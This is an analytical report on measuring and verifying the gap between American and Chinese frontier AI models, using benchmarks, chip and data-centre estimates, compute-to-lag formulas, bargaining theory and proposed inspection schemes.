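*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the research programme SPAR, tracked 447 models and compared three measures of the gap between the best American and Chinese ones. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the measure. These are percentages of scores, which have the weaknesses already described, and the data end in March 2026. But the study shows that an analyst can produce a small or a large gap from the same results by choosing the measure.

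SPAR also compared developers' published scores with independent testers' scores for the same model on the same test. Across 194 such comparisons, the developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average. This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies (p = 0.29), so there is no good evidence that Chinese developers exaggerate more, although a sample of this size could miss a modest difference.

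If both sides inflate their scores equally, comparing the developers' own figures still gives roughly the right gap. But taking the Chinese score from the developer and the American score from an independent tester makes the gap look 5 points smaller, which would be enough to hide the whole gap on most of the science and mathematics tests that CAISI used. Such mixing is hard to avoid because independent results are scarce. SPAR's 447 models and 291 tests make about 130,000 possible pairings, and only 194 had both a developer's score and an independent one.

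Independent testers disagree mainly because they use different mixes of tests. Inflated scores cannot explain their disagreement. Tests of hacking, held-out programming and abstract reasoning put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones, while Arena and the Intelligence Index put them up to about three months behind. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index in July, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. On that reading, the two groups of estimates are compatible, and Chinese models in mid-2026 were almost as useful as American ones for ordinary work but about half a year behind on the hardest tasks.

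### Objections to the examiners

CAISI is not a neutral examiner. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also keeps the Entity List, a trade blacklist that includes Z.ai. In September 2025, it announced its first tests of DeepSeek's models under a headline about the models' "Shortcomings and Risks", and reported that they were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

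This is a good reason to check CAISI's numbers against other evidence, and the available evidence suggests they are sound. Epoch AI, which is not part of any government, used different tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro nine months behind, one month more than CAISI did. UK AISI's estimates for hacking are similar to CAISI's, although Britain is a close American ally. CAISI has also published results that its government might not welcome. In May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven tests, though it had said the year before that DeepSeek's models lagged on cost.

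Publishing PortBench would let outsiders check the results, but it would also let developers train on the tasks. ExploitBench, which is public, also shows a large gap, so that finding does not depend on secret tests alone. However, a Chinese laboratory could repeat only half of the ExploitBench comparison. It could run Kimi K3, but not the versions of the American models that CAISI and UK AISI tested, which had their safeguards switched off and are not available to the public.

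The examiners may also fail to get a foreign model's best performance. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 and noted that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on those tests. UK AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to open-weight models and says it probably underestimates them slightly as a result.

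Token limits could be another handicap, because a model that thinks at length may run out before it has finished. UK AISI raised the limit for its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, and the open-weight models still matched the same American ones. Its longer simulated attacks allow 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.6. Tests that give each model the same number of tokens do not measure that advantage.

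Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests, which raises its scores more than its general ability. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, who works for Anthropic, describes Kimi K3 as brittle in a way that suggests this kind of tuning, but this is an impression rather than a measurement. The larger gaps on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are better evidence of tuning, although a real weakness in unfamiliar tasks would also produce them. A planner would reach the same conclusion in either case, because most tasks in a war would not be on any public test.

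### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower acquire some of a leader's abilities without repeating the research. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities taken from American models, and says federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect their outputs.

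Distillation could distort test scores because a student model learns only from the answers its teacher gives. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking. A company that collected Claude's answers would therefore get many about general knowledge and programming, but few about attacking browsers. The student would do well on ordinary tests and poorly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did.

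Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which left little time to collect outputs and train on them. GLM-5.2 had the opposite profile, lagging less in cyber than in general capability. Z.ai's next model came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, an ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. scaling01 is certain that distillation contributed to Chinese progress, but also lists simpler causes, such as a follower already knowing which research directions work.

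A score gained through distillation still reflects real ability on the tasks tested. A Chinese army that runs Kimi K3 has a model that writes good software, wherever the ability came from. But the score is a poorer guide to performance on other tasks, and to how fast China could advance if American companies cut off access. Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of a crackdown on distillation, export controls and the state of Chinese chips.

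### The range for released models

As of early December 2026, the best released American models probably lead the best Chinese ones in general capability by about four to nine months. The low end comes from Kimi K3's position on Epoch AI's index in July, and the high end from DeepSeek V4 Pro's in April. The latest scores make the upper half of the range somewhat more likely. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 12 points in October, and GLM-5.4 trailed GPT-6.2 Sol by 15 points in an early December comparison. Part of that increase reflects the harder tests that Artificial Analysis adopted in October. The fullest government tests of general capability described here date from May and July, before either side released its newest models.

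The estimated lag in cyber operations is four to seven months, and judging by GLM-5.3, the lag in building attacks seems to be near the low end of that range. For everyday questions and routine coding, the evidence from the summer and early autumn is consistent with anything from near parity to a three-month lag.

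## Estimating what a rival has not released

A state's released models show only the minimum that its AI can do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

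Chinese developers may hold models back too. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks in August. An army that adapted a model for its own use would also have no reason to announce it.

The gap between released models can be larger or smaller than the real gap. Suppose tests of released models put China six months behind. If the best unreleased American models are four months ahead of the released ones, and the best unreleased Chinese models are only one month ahead, China is really nine months behind. If those figures are reversed, China is three months behind.

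To estimate the real gap, a government needs observable indicators of a rival's hidden capability. Chips and electricity are the most useful, because training a frontier model takes so much of both that a state's supply of them limits what it can have trained.

### Chips made, imported and smuggled

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Given both the number of chips and their performance, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

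Analysts can check such an estimate against the supply of parts. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply data fast enough that they don't sit idle, and Huawei has far less of it than Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The conclusion that Chinese production is far behind could therefore be right even if an analyst's estimate of memory smuggling is far off.

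But Chinese companies also use foreign chips, some of them smuggled. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have reached China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that estimates China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons, in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Those chips are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, so an estimate that counted only them would leave out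 more compute than it included.

Rented compute can also appear or disappear quickly. In November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the company's search for chips in Europe. American law did not then prevent cloud providers there from renting chips to Chinese customers. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot dropped a deal for chips in Indonesia the same week the United States announced a rule restricting remote access.

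Even an exact count of chips would leave doubt about how much computing they can do. Cottier and Bye use Huawei's disclosures to rate its 910C chip at 76 percent of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers measured 60 percent. Using the lower figure cuts the estimated compute of those chips by about a fifth. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, which is one reason real performance may fall short of the specification.

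### Data centres seen by satellite

The largest computing sites are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find them from satellite images. They look for cooling equipment around a building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and the number of fans, and calculate the power that the computers use:

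IT power = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. The model once gave an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

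Cottier and Bye applied the method to Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. They left out one of its three zones, where the buildings looked almost identical to the others but had far fewer cooling towers. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. Water vapour seemed to hang over one cooling tower, and some fans had left coloured "ghosts", which meant their blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also counts parked cars as a clue. It concludes that three of the buildings were operating by August 2026 and used 170 megawatts, after allowing for empty racks.

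Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. The range is wide, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times the compute of the central estimate and eight times that of the highest.

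The method works less well for a whole country. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss and could together hold a lot of compute. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious fans outside. A state that wanted to hide its compute could copy that design or use many small sites. However, Epoch AI expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

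Satellite estimates also go out of date quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Other analysts may find the estimates hard to reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

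### From megawatts to operations

An analyst who knows a site's power can estimate the largest model that a company could have trained there. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site can then run about 70,000 chips. The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

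Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. If about 72,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 percent utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

These inputs roughly describe an H100. Horinger's chips each need a similar amount of power, about 1.5 kilowatts, but do less computation, so 100 megawatts there supports the equivalent of 48,000 H100s. The figures in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* imply about 84,000 for the same power at that site. The same power would support about 120,000 with Nvidia's GB200 servers. The table changes one input at a time. The range for power is Epoch AI's margin of error, and the ranges for utilisation and length are illustrative.

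| Input | Range | Operations (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 71 to 140 megawatts | 1.8 to 3.5 |
| Type of chip | Horinger's Ascends to Nvidia's GB200 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
| Utilisation | 25 to 50 percent | 1.5 to 3.1 |
| Length of run | 60 to 150 days | 1.5 to 3.7 |

If the errors are independent, the result is probably between about 1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. If they all skew the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as 0.4 × 10^26 or as high as 11 × 10^26.

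Definitions can cause errors of similar size. If 100 megawatts is the power of the whole site, including cooling, Epoch AI's usual allowances reduce the result to about 2 × 10^26. The number format also matters. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but almost twice as many with the 8-bit numbers that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. Counting one country's operations in 16-bit and the other's in 8-bit would therefore distort the ratio between them by a factor of almost two.

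### From operations to months

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so the number of operations alone does not determine how good a model is. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) reports that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Analysts therefore use "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

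If the leader's training runs double in size every seven months, as the largest sites have, and its methods double in efficiency every eight, its effective compute doubles every 3.7 months (1 / (1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 3.7). The follower's lag in months is then roughly

lag ≈ 3.7 × log₂(leader's effective compute / follower's effective compute)

Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.7 months to the lag. In the example, the number of operations could be anywhere from 1 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and this fivefold range makes the lag uncertain by almost nine months.

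Satellites cannot show how efficient the rival's methods are. If an analyst can tell only that they are between half and twice as efficient as the leader's, the estimate spans a factor of four, which is equivalent to another seven and a half months of uncertainty. The two uncertainties combine to about eleven months if they are independent. Tests of released models put the Chinese lag at about four to nine months, a range of only five months.

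The formula also seems to overestimate China's lag. If both countries' methods are equally efficient, a 14-fold difference in compute, like that between Colossus 2 and Horinger, implies a lag of 14 months. The 25-fold difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's output implies a lag of 17 months. Neither ratio compares actual training runs, and both growth rates are approximate. But both estimates are much longer than the lag in test results, and rented chips, smuggling and distillation all help explain the difference.

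### Papers, tenders and loan records

Research papers show which methods a country's scientists know and sometimes which hardware they used, and their author lists show where skilled people work. GAO notes that attracting top researchers from abroad strengthens a country and weakens the countries they leave. Papers and author lists are better evidence of a country's potential than of what a particular model can do, and they omit the people and methods that companies and armies keep secret.

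A sudden halt in publication can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A similar halt in AI would be harder to interpret, because companies also stop publishing to protect their profits.

Budgets and tenders show what a government is trying to buy. A tender for software to coordinate drones is more direct evidence of military intent than any chip count. But armies don't advertise secret purchases, and a tender doesn't prove that anyone has built a working system.

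Loan records can reveal hardware that no company would announce, because Chinese firms pledge servers as security. Bloomberg found documents showing that Moonshot had agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which companies need a US licence to sell to China. Stan reports that the servers were in Qingyang, in western China, and that their owner had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The rent was about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at 350 percent above the going American rate, suggesting that such chips were still scarce in China.

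Moonshot disputed the documents and denied having any business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The deal was also small, covering 256 chips if each server holds the usual eight, which is less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar case involving a single rack of Nvidia's GB300s in Shanghai. Such cases show that restricted chips get through, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many.

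The records can also be ambiguous about the hardware. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of a credit registry run by China's central bank. One entry lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaflops, or almost 10^15 operations a second each. That would fit either the H100, which the United States bars from China, or the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell there until October 2023. The documents do not show whether the chips were restricted or how the equipment entered the country. An arm of AVIC, a state-backed aviation and defence conglomerate, financed some of the servers, but this is not evidence that the army used them.

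### Human sources and intercepted messages

An informant or an intercepted message can reveal what satellite images cannot, such as a laboratory's internal test results or an army's plans for a model. Stolen parameters would be even more useful, because the state that stole them could test the model itself. Intelligence agencies rarely publish such material, so the best public examples come from journalists and leaks.

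Mills's sources revealed that stronger models exist, which outsiders could not have measured, but "far more powerful" cannot be converted into points or months. People inside a company may also exaggerate, misunderstand other teams' work or have a cause to promote. Some of the people Mills spoke to want companies to stop training new models.

Analysts can sometimes check what an insider says. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with technical papers, company disclosures and supply-chain data. It assesses, for instance, whether the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips is plausible.

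Insiders can also give early warning. People familiar with DeepSeek's plans described a site of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Satellite images can confirm such a plan only once construction begins, and the company may change the plan before then.

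### Two surprises: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released a little more than four months earlier. Many people had expected a larger gap because of American restrictions on chip exports. In December 2024, DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. The report gives a total of 2.8 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those chips need only about 3 megawatts, so satellite images would have been of little help in estimating the gap. At 40 percent utilisation, the run comes to about 4 × 10^24 operations, a sixtieth of the total in the 100-megawatt example.

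The best warning was the V3 report, which anyone could read weeks before R1 came out. But readers had to trust DeepSeek's figures, and the total training cost in the report excluded earlier research and experiments.

Egan argues that R1's efficiency was consistent with known trends. But if the compute required halves every eight months, it would have fallen by only about 30 percent in the four months between o1 and R1. Any larger saving must have had other causes, and OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate the saving. Egan mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by distilling o1 or through conversations at Silicon Valley parties, neither of which could be detected by counting chips.

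Kimi K3 was a similar surprise. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the model drew attention when Moonshot released it in July 2026 because it came close to the leading American models, although the company had comparatively limited compute. On Epoch AI's index it was five months behind, far less than the 14 to 17 months implied by the comparison of Chinese and American hardware.

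Within a week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). If he was right, even a perfect survey of data centres inside China would have missed some of the compute behind its best model. American agencies may have known about the chips earlier, but Kratsios gave this explanation publicly only after the model had surprised people.

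Others repeated the claim with more certainty than Kratsios had expressed. In the quoted sentence, he used the word "likely" and did not name K3. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), published on 31 July, the researcher Chris McGuire said the White House had stated that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. A minister who read only McGuire's version would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

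In both cases, the model was better than the known hardware suggested. This may partly reflect selection bias, since disappointing Chinese models do not make headlines. Even so, the two cases are a reason not to infer from a low chip count that a rival's models are weak.

### What official assessments measure

American intelligence agencies have sources that outside analysts lack, but they publish little about the size of the lead. The unclassified Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. It also judged that the Chinese army probably planned to use language models for deception and to support attacks on networks. These judgements concern intentions, and the assessment did not estimate the gap in points or months. Classified versions may be more precise,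 but they are not available to the public or to Beijing.

GAO's framework lists things analysts can measure under science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. It distinguishes "drivers", which cause or enable an outcome, from "signals", which describe progress towards it. In a study of frontier models, for example, chip supply would be a driver and the test scores of released models would be a signal.

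The framework covers broad national trends and does not measure changes in a particular organisation's software or hardware. An analyst could use it to judge whether China is likely to keep up over several years, but not to estimate what a Chinese laboratory has already built and not released.

### What Chinese analysts can see

American computing sites are easier to study than Chinese ones. Local governments in the United States publish building and air-quality permits, which often give the number and size of a site's backup generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six separate sources on power, with estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Companies also publish some figures, and Elon Musk has posted about his data centres on X. American journalists report what employees say about unreleased models, and Chinese analysts can read those reports.

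Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so Washington can test China's best released models, but it has to guess at much of the compute behind them. Beijing can estimate American compute quite well but cannot test the strongest American models, because the leading American companies keep them unreleased.

Chinese analysts know that American companies have far more compute, and they have read that these companies' unreleased models are much stronger, but they cannot reliably measure how much stronger. If Chinese planners prepare for the worst case, they have to allow for an American lead much larger than any test of released models has shown.

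## Making an estimate that both rivals can trust

The United States could reduce Chinese planners' guesswork by telling them how strong its unreleased models are, but they would have little reason to believe it. A government's own estimate has to convince only its own ministers, but an estimate that both states accept needs evidence that the models' owner is willing to show and that the rival knows the owner could not have faked.

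### Why announcements carry little weight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when a negotiated settlement would leave both better off, and explained why rivals cannot simply tell each other how strong they are. In his example, two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it will win, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

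A rough shared estimate of who is stronger may be enough. With these costs, the two sides have room for a deal unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent.

Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so both could gain by pooling what they know. He also accepts that analysts with the same facts may disagree because the world is complicated. In AI, for example, public test results for Kimi K3 supported estimates of its lag ranging from about one month to more than five. Rivals would therefore have to agree on a measure as well as share their results.

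Fearon argues that states do not pool their information because each has an incentive to mislead the other. A state that seems strong may deter challenges and win concessions. Suppose a follower could make the leader more cautious by announcing that it had excellent AI. A follower with poor AI would make the same announcement, so the leader would ignore any such announcement. Fearon proves a version of this result for his bargaining model, in which an announcement that doesn't directly affect payoffs leaves the risk of war unchanged. States that deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations may be an exception, because they can build a reputation for honesty.

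In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

An announcement is more informative if making it has consequences that a weaker or less determined state would not accept. Fearon lists five common ways to create such consequences, and one of them is building weapons. This is a problem for the claim that knowing who leads in AI could lower arms spending, because a state that bought autonomous weapons to prove the quality of its AI would be spending the money that a shared estimate was supposed to save.

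States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got a better offer if Russia had known how good the Japanese army was. But the Russians would not have believed a claim of strength, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning if it had explained its plans.

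A leader in AI has a similar problem. If it shows how its model would break into a rival's networks, the rival can repair the flaws. It may also fear that others will copy its methods or attack before its lead grows. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain when their power changes. In that situation, proving a lead could be more dangerous than leaving rivals unsure of it.

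### What inspection gives away

A state that does not believe its rival's claims can ask to check them itself. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine why this rarely works, even though both sides would save money by limiting their weapons.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. Each attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitor still detects it with probability τ. A deal saves the two states a total of S, and the cheat is better off by G if it succeeds in arming than if the deal simply breaks down. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

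[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the most that a cheating state can expect to lose when the deal collapses, which happens if the state succeeds in arming or the monitor catches it trying. The right side is what the state can expect to gain from cheating.

Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 2. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the monitor needs to detect only about 6 percent of failed attempts. The monitor must detect 25 percent if the chance is 20 percent, and 50 percent if the chance is 30 percent. Monitoring therefore has to be much closer when a state can gain a new capability quickly, as it can in AI.

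Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. In many cases, no level of openness meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection had no side effects, enough of it would make a deal possible however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitor would see cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal.

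Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the rest of the world, and this failure contributed to the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries.

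A state that refuses to let others test its AI may be hiding a weak model, a strong one, or a secret unrelated to AI.

### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspecting a rival's AI model could let a state copy it, a risk that does not arise when inspectors count missiles. A model's weights (its trained parameters) are a computer file, and a state that copied the file would have the model's capabilities. A state that learned the training methods could use them on its own models.

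Even test results can help a competitor. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could point rivals towards research they had not thought promising. She advises the British and American institutes on what to share with a network of institutes in other countries. By default, she would withhold weights, private datasets, algorithmic secrets and test results for unreleased models, but she sees little risk in sharing testing standards. If institutes should be this careful with partners, the United States and China will probably agree on how to test a model long before they exchange results.

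Civilian use also makes AI harder to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States do not want arms control to restrict the civilian ones. A general-purpose model may have no separate military version to examine, so an inspector who tests its usefulness in war would also be examining a company's main product.

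An estimate is less demanding than a ban in that it can be approximate. An examiner could report that one state was six to nine months ahead without giving a score in any subject. A defence ministry would find that useful, but a rival laboratory would learn very little from it.

### Public demonstrations

The simplest way to prove a capability is to use it in public. An open-weight release is very convincing because any government can test the model, but it also gives the capability away.

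A mathematical proof reveals much less. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a computer can check one that is written in a suitable formal language. Chinese mathematicians could therefore check a result obtained with an unreleased American model without seeing the model. But they could not confirm how much people helped the model, how many attempts it made or how much compute it used.

A demonstration proves only the minimum a system can do, and the owner chooses which demonstrations to give. Chow (2026) reported on 22 July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly reduced the American lead from months to weeks. Within days, the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a large American lead in hacking. Chow also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the AI competition for the American Enterprise Institute,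 a Washington think tank: "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on."

### Supervised tests on the owner's premises

A test under agreed rules would be harder to manipulate. The two governments would first agree on the subjects, the time limits and the scoring. A neutral examiner would write new tasks and give both governments a digital fingerprint of them. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a task. Each model's owner would run it on the owner's own computers, disconnected from outside networks. The examiner would enter the same tasks in both countries at the same time and take away only the scores.

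The weights would never leave the building, but scores in separate subjects would still reveal where a model was weak. The owner would also see the tasks, so the examiner could not use them again.

The examiner's equipment might also contain spyware. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, addresses a similar risk. The observed country may inspect the aircraft to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In an AI test, the owner could similarly supply the computers and let the examiner inspect them.

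An examiner could detect exaggeration more easily than concealment. The state that was behind could not make a weak model solve hard new tasks unless people or a better model secretly supplied the answers. But the leader could hide its strength by submitting an older model or training its best one to fail. A supervised test could therefore show Washington that a Chinese claim was true, but it would not rule out the stronger, unreleased American models that Beijing worries about.

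Parts of this arrangement already exist. Government institutes test frontier models, and Britain and the United States have carried out joint assessments, which set a precedent for cooperation between allies. A neutral examiner working for two rivals is still only a proposal.

### Declared data centres and chip records

Checks on hardware could limit how much stronger a hidden model might be. Each state could declare its large computing sites and how much power they use. Its rival could check the list by satellite, with the methods Epoch AI already uses, or by sending inspectors.

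A visit would show which chips a site contains, which satellite images cannot show. If inspectors confirmed the chip type and the power at a 100-megawatt site, the fivefold range of estimates for a 100-day training run would narrow to roughly 1.2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 operations. Uncertainty about the lag would then fall from almost nine months to about six.

Visits would also reveal the layout of the site, including the power lines and cooling equipment that an attacker would want to hit. A Chinese site might contain restricted Nvidia chips, and American inspectors who saw them could help their government cut off the supply. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than an open one, because inspectors learn more from them. That would make visits worse for Beijing than for Washington, since building permits and press reports already describe many American sites. A list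 of sites in China would also omit the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The remaining six months of uncertainty come from not knowing how efficiently the chips ran or for how long. Chips could in principle record both. In one possible design, each chip counts its operations and periodically saves a signed fingerprint of the model in training. The developer later declares its training runs. Inspectors pick random segments of those runs, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the resulting fingerprints with the saved ones.

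Inspectors would have to repeat only a small sample of the training. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches of training, a random check of 60 would include at least one false stretch about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). But the inspectors' computers would need the weights and the training data to repeat a stretch, so the inspectors would have to work in a room where neither side could secretly copy anything. The check would also miss training on chips that a state had not declared, because there would be no record of it to check.

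Such records are still a proposal for agreements between states. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a simpler approach, in which AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and an independent auditor checks the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 percent for research into more capable models and 19 percent for serving customers. Their plan is for companies, but figures like these would also help a rival government judge how much of a country's compute goes into building better models.

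Even with perfect records of a rival's compute, a state would be unsure how efficient the rival's training methods are. The rival could remove that doubt directly only by revealing its methods.

Supervised tests avoid this problem because they measure what a model can do, however its owner trained it. But they cover only declared models, so they would work best combined with hardware checks, which would limit how far ahead an undeclared model could be.

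### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Rivals would also have to choose what to measure. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share one measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. He wants them to adopt common limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. His proposal is about the pace of development, but a measure that competing companies accept might also serve competing states.

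A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

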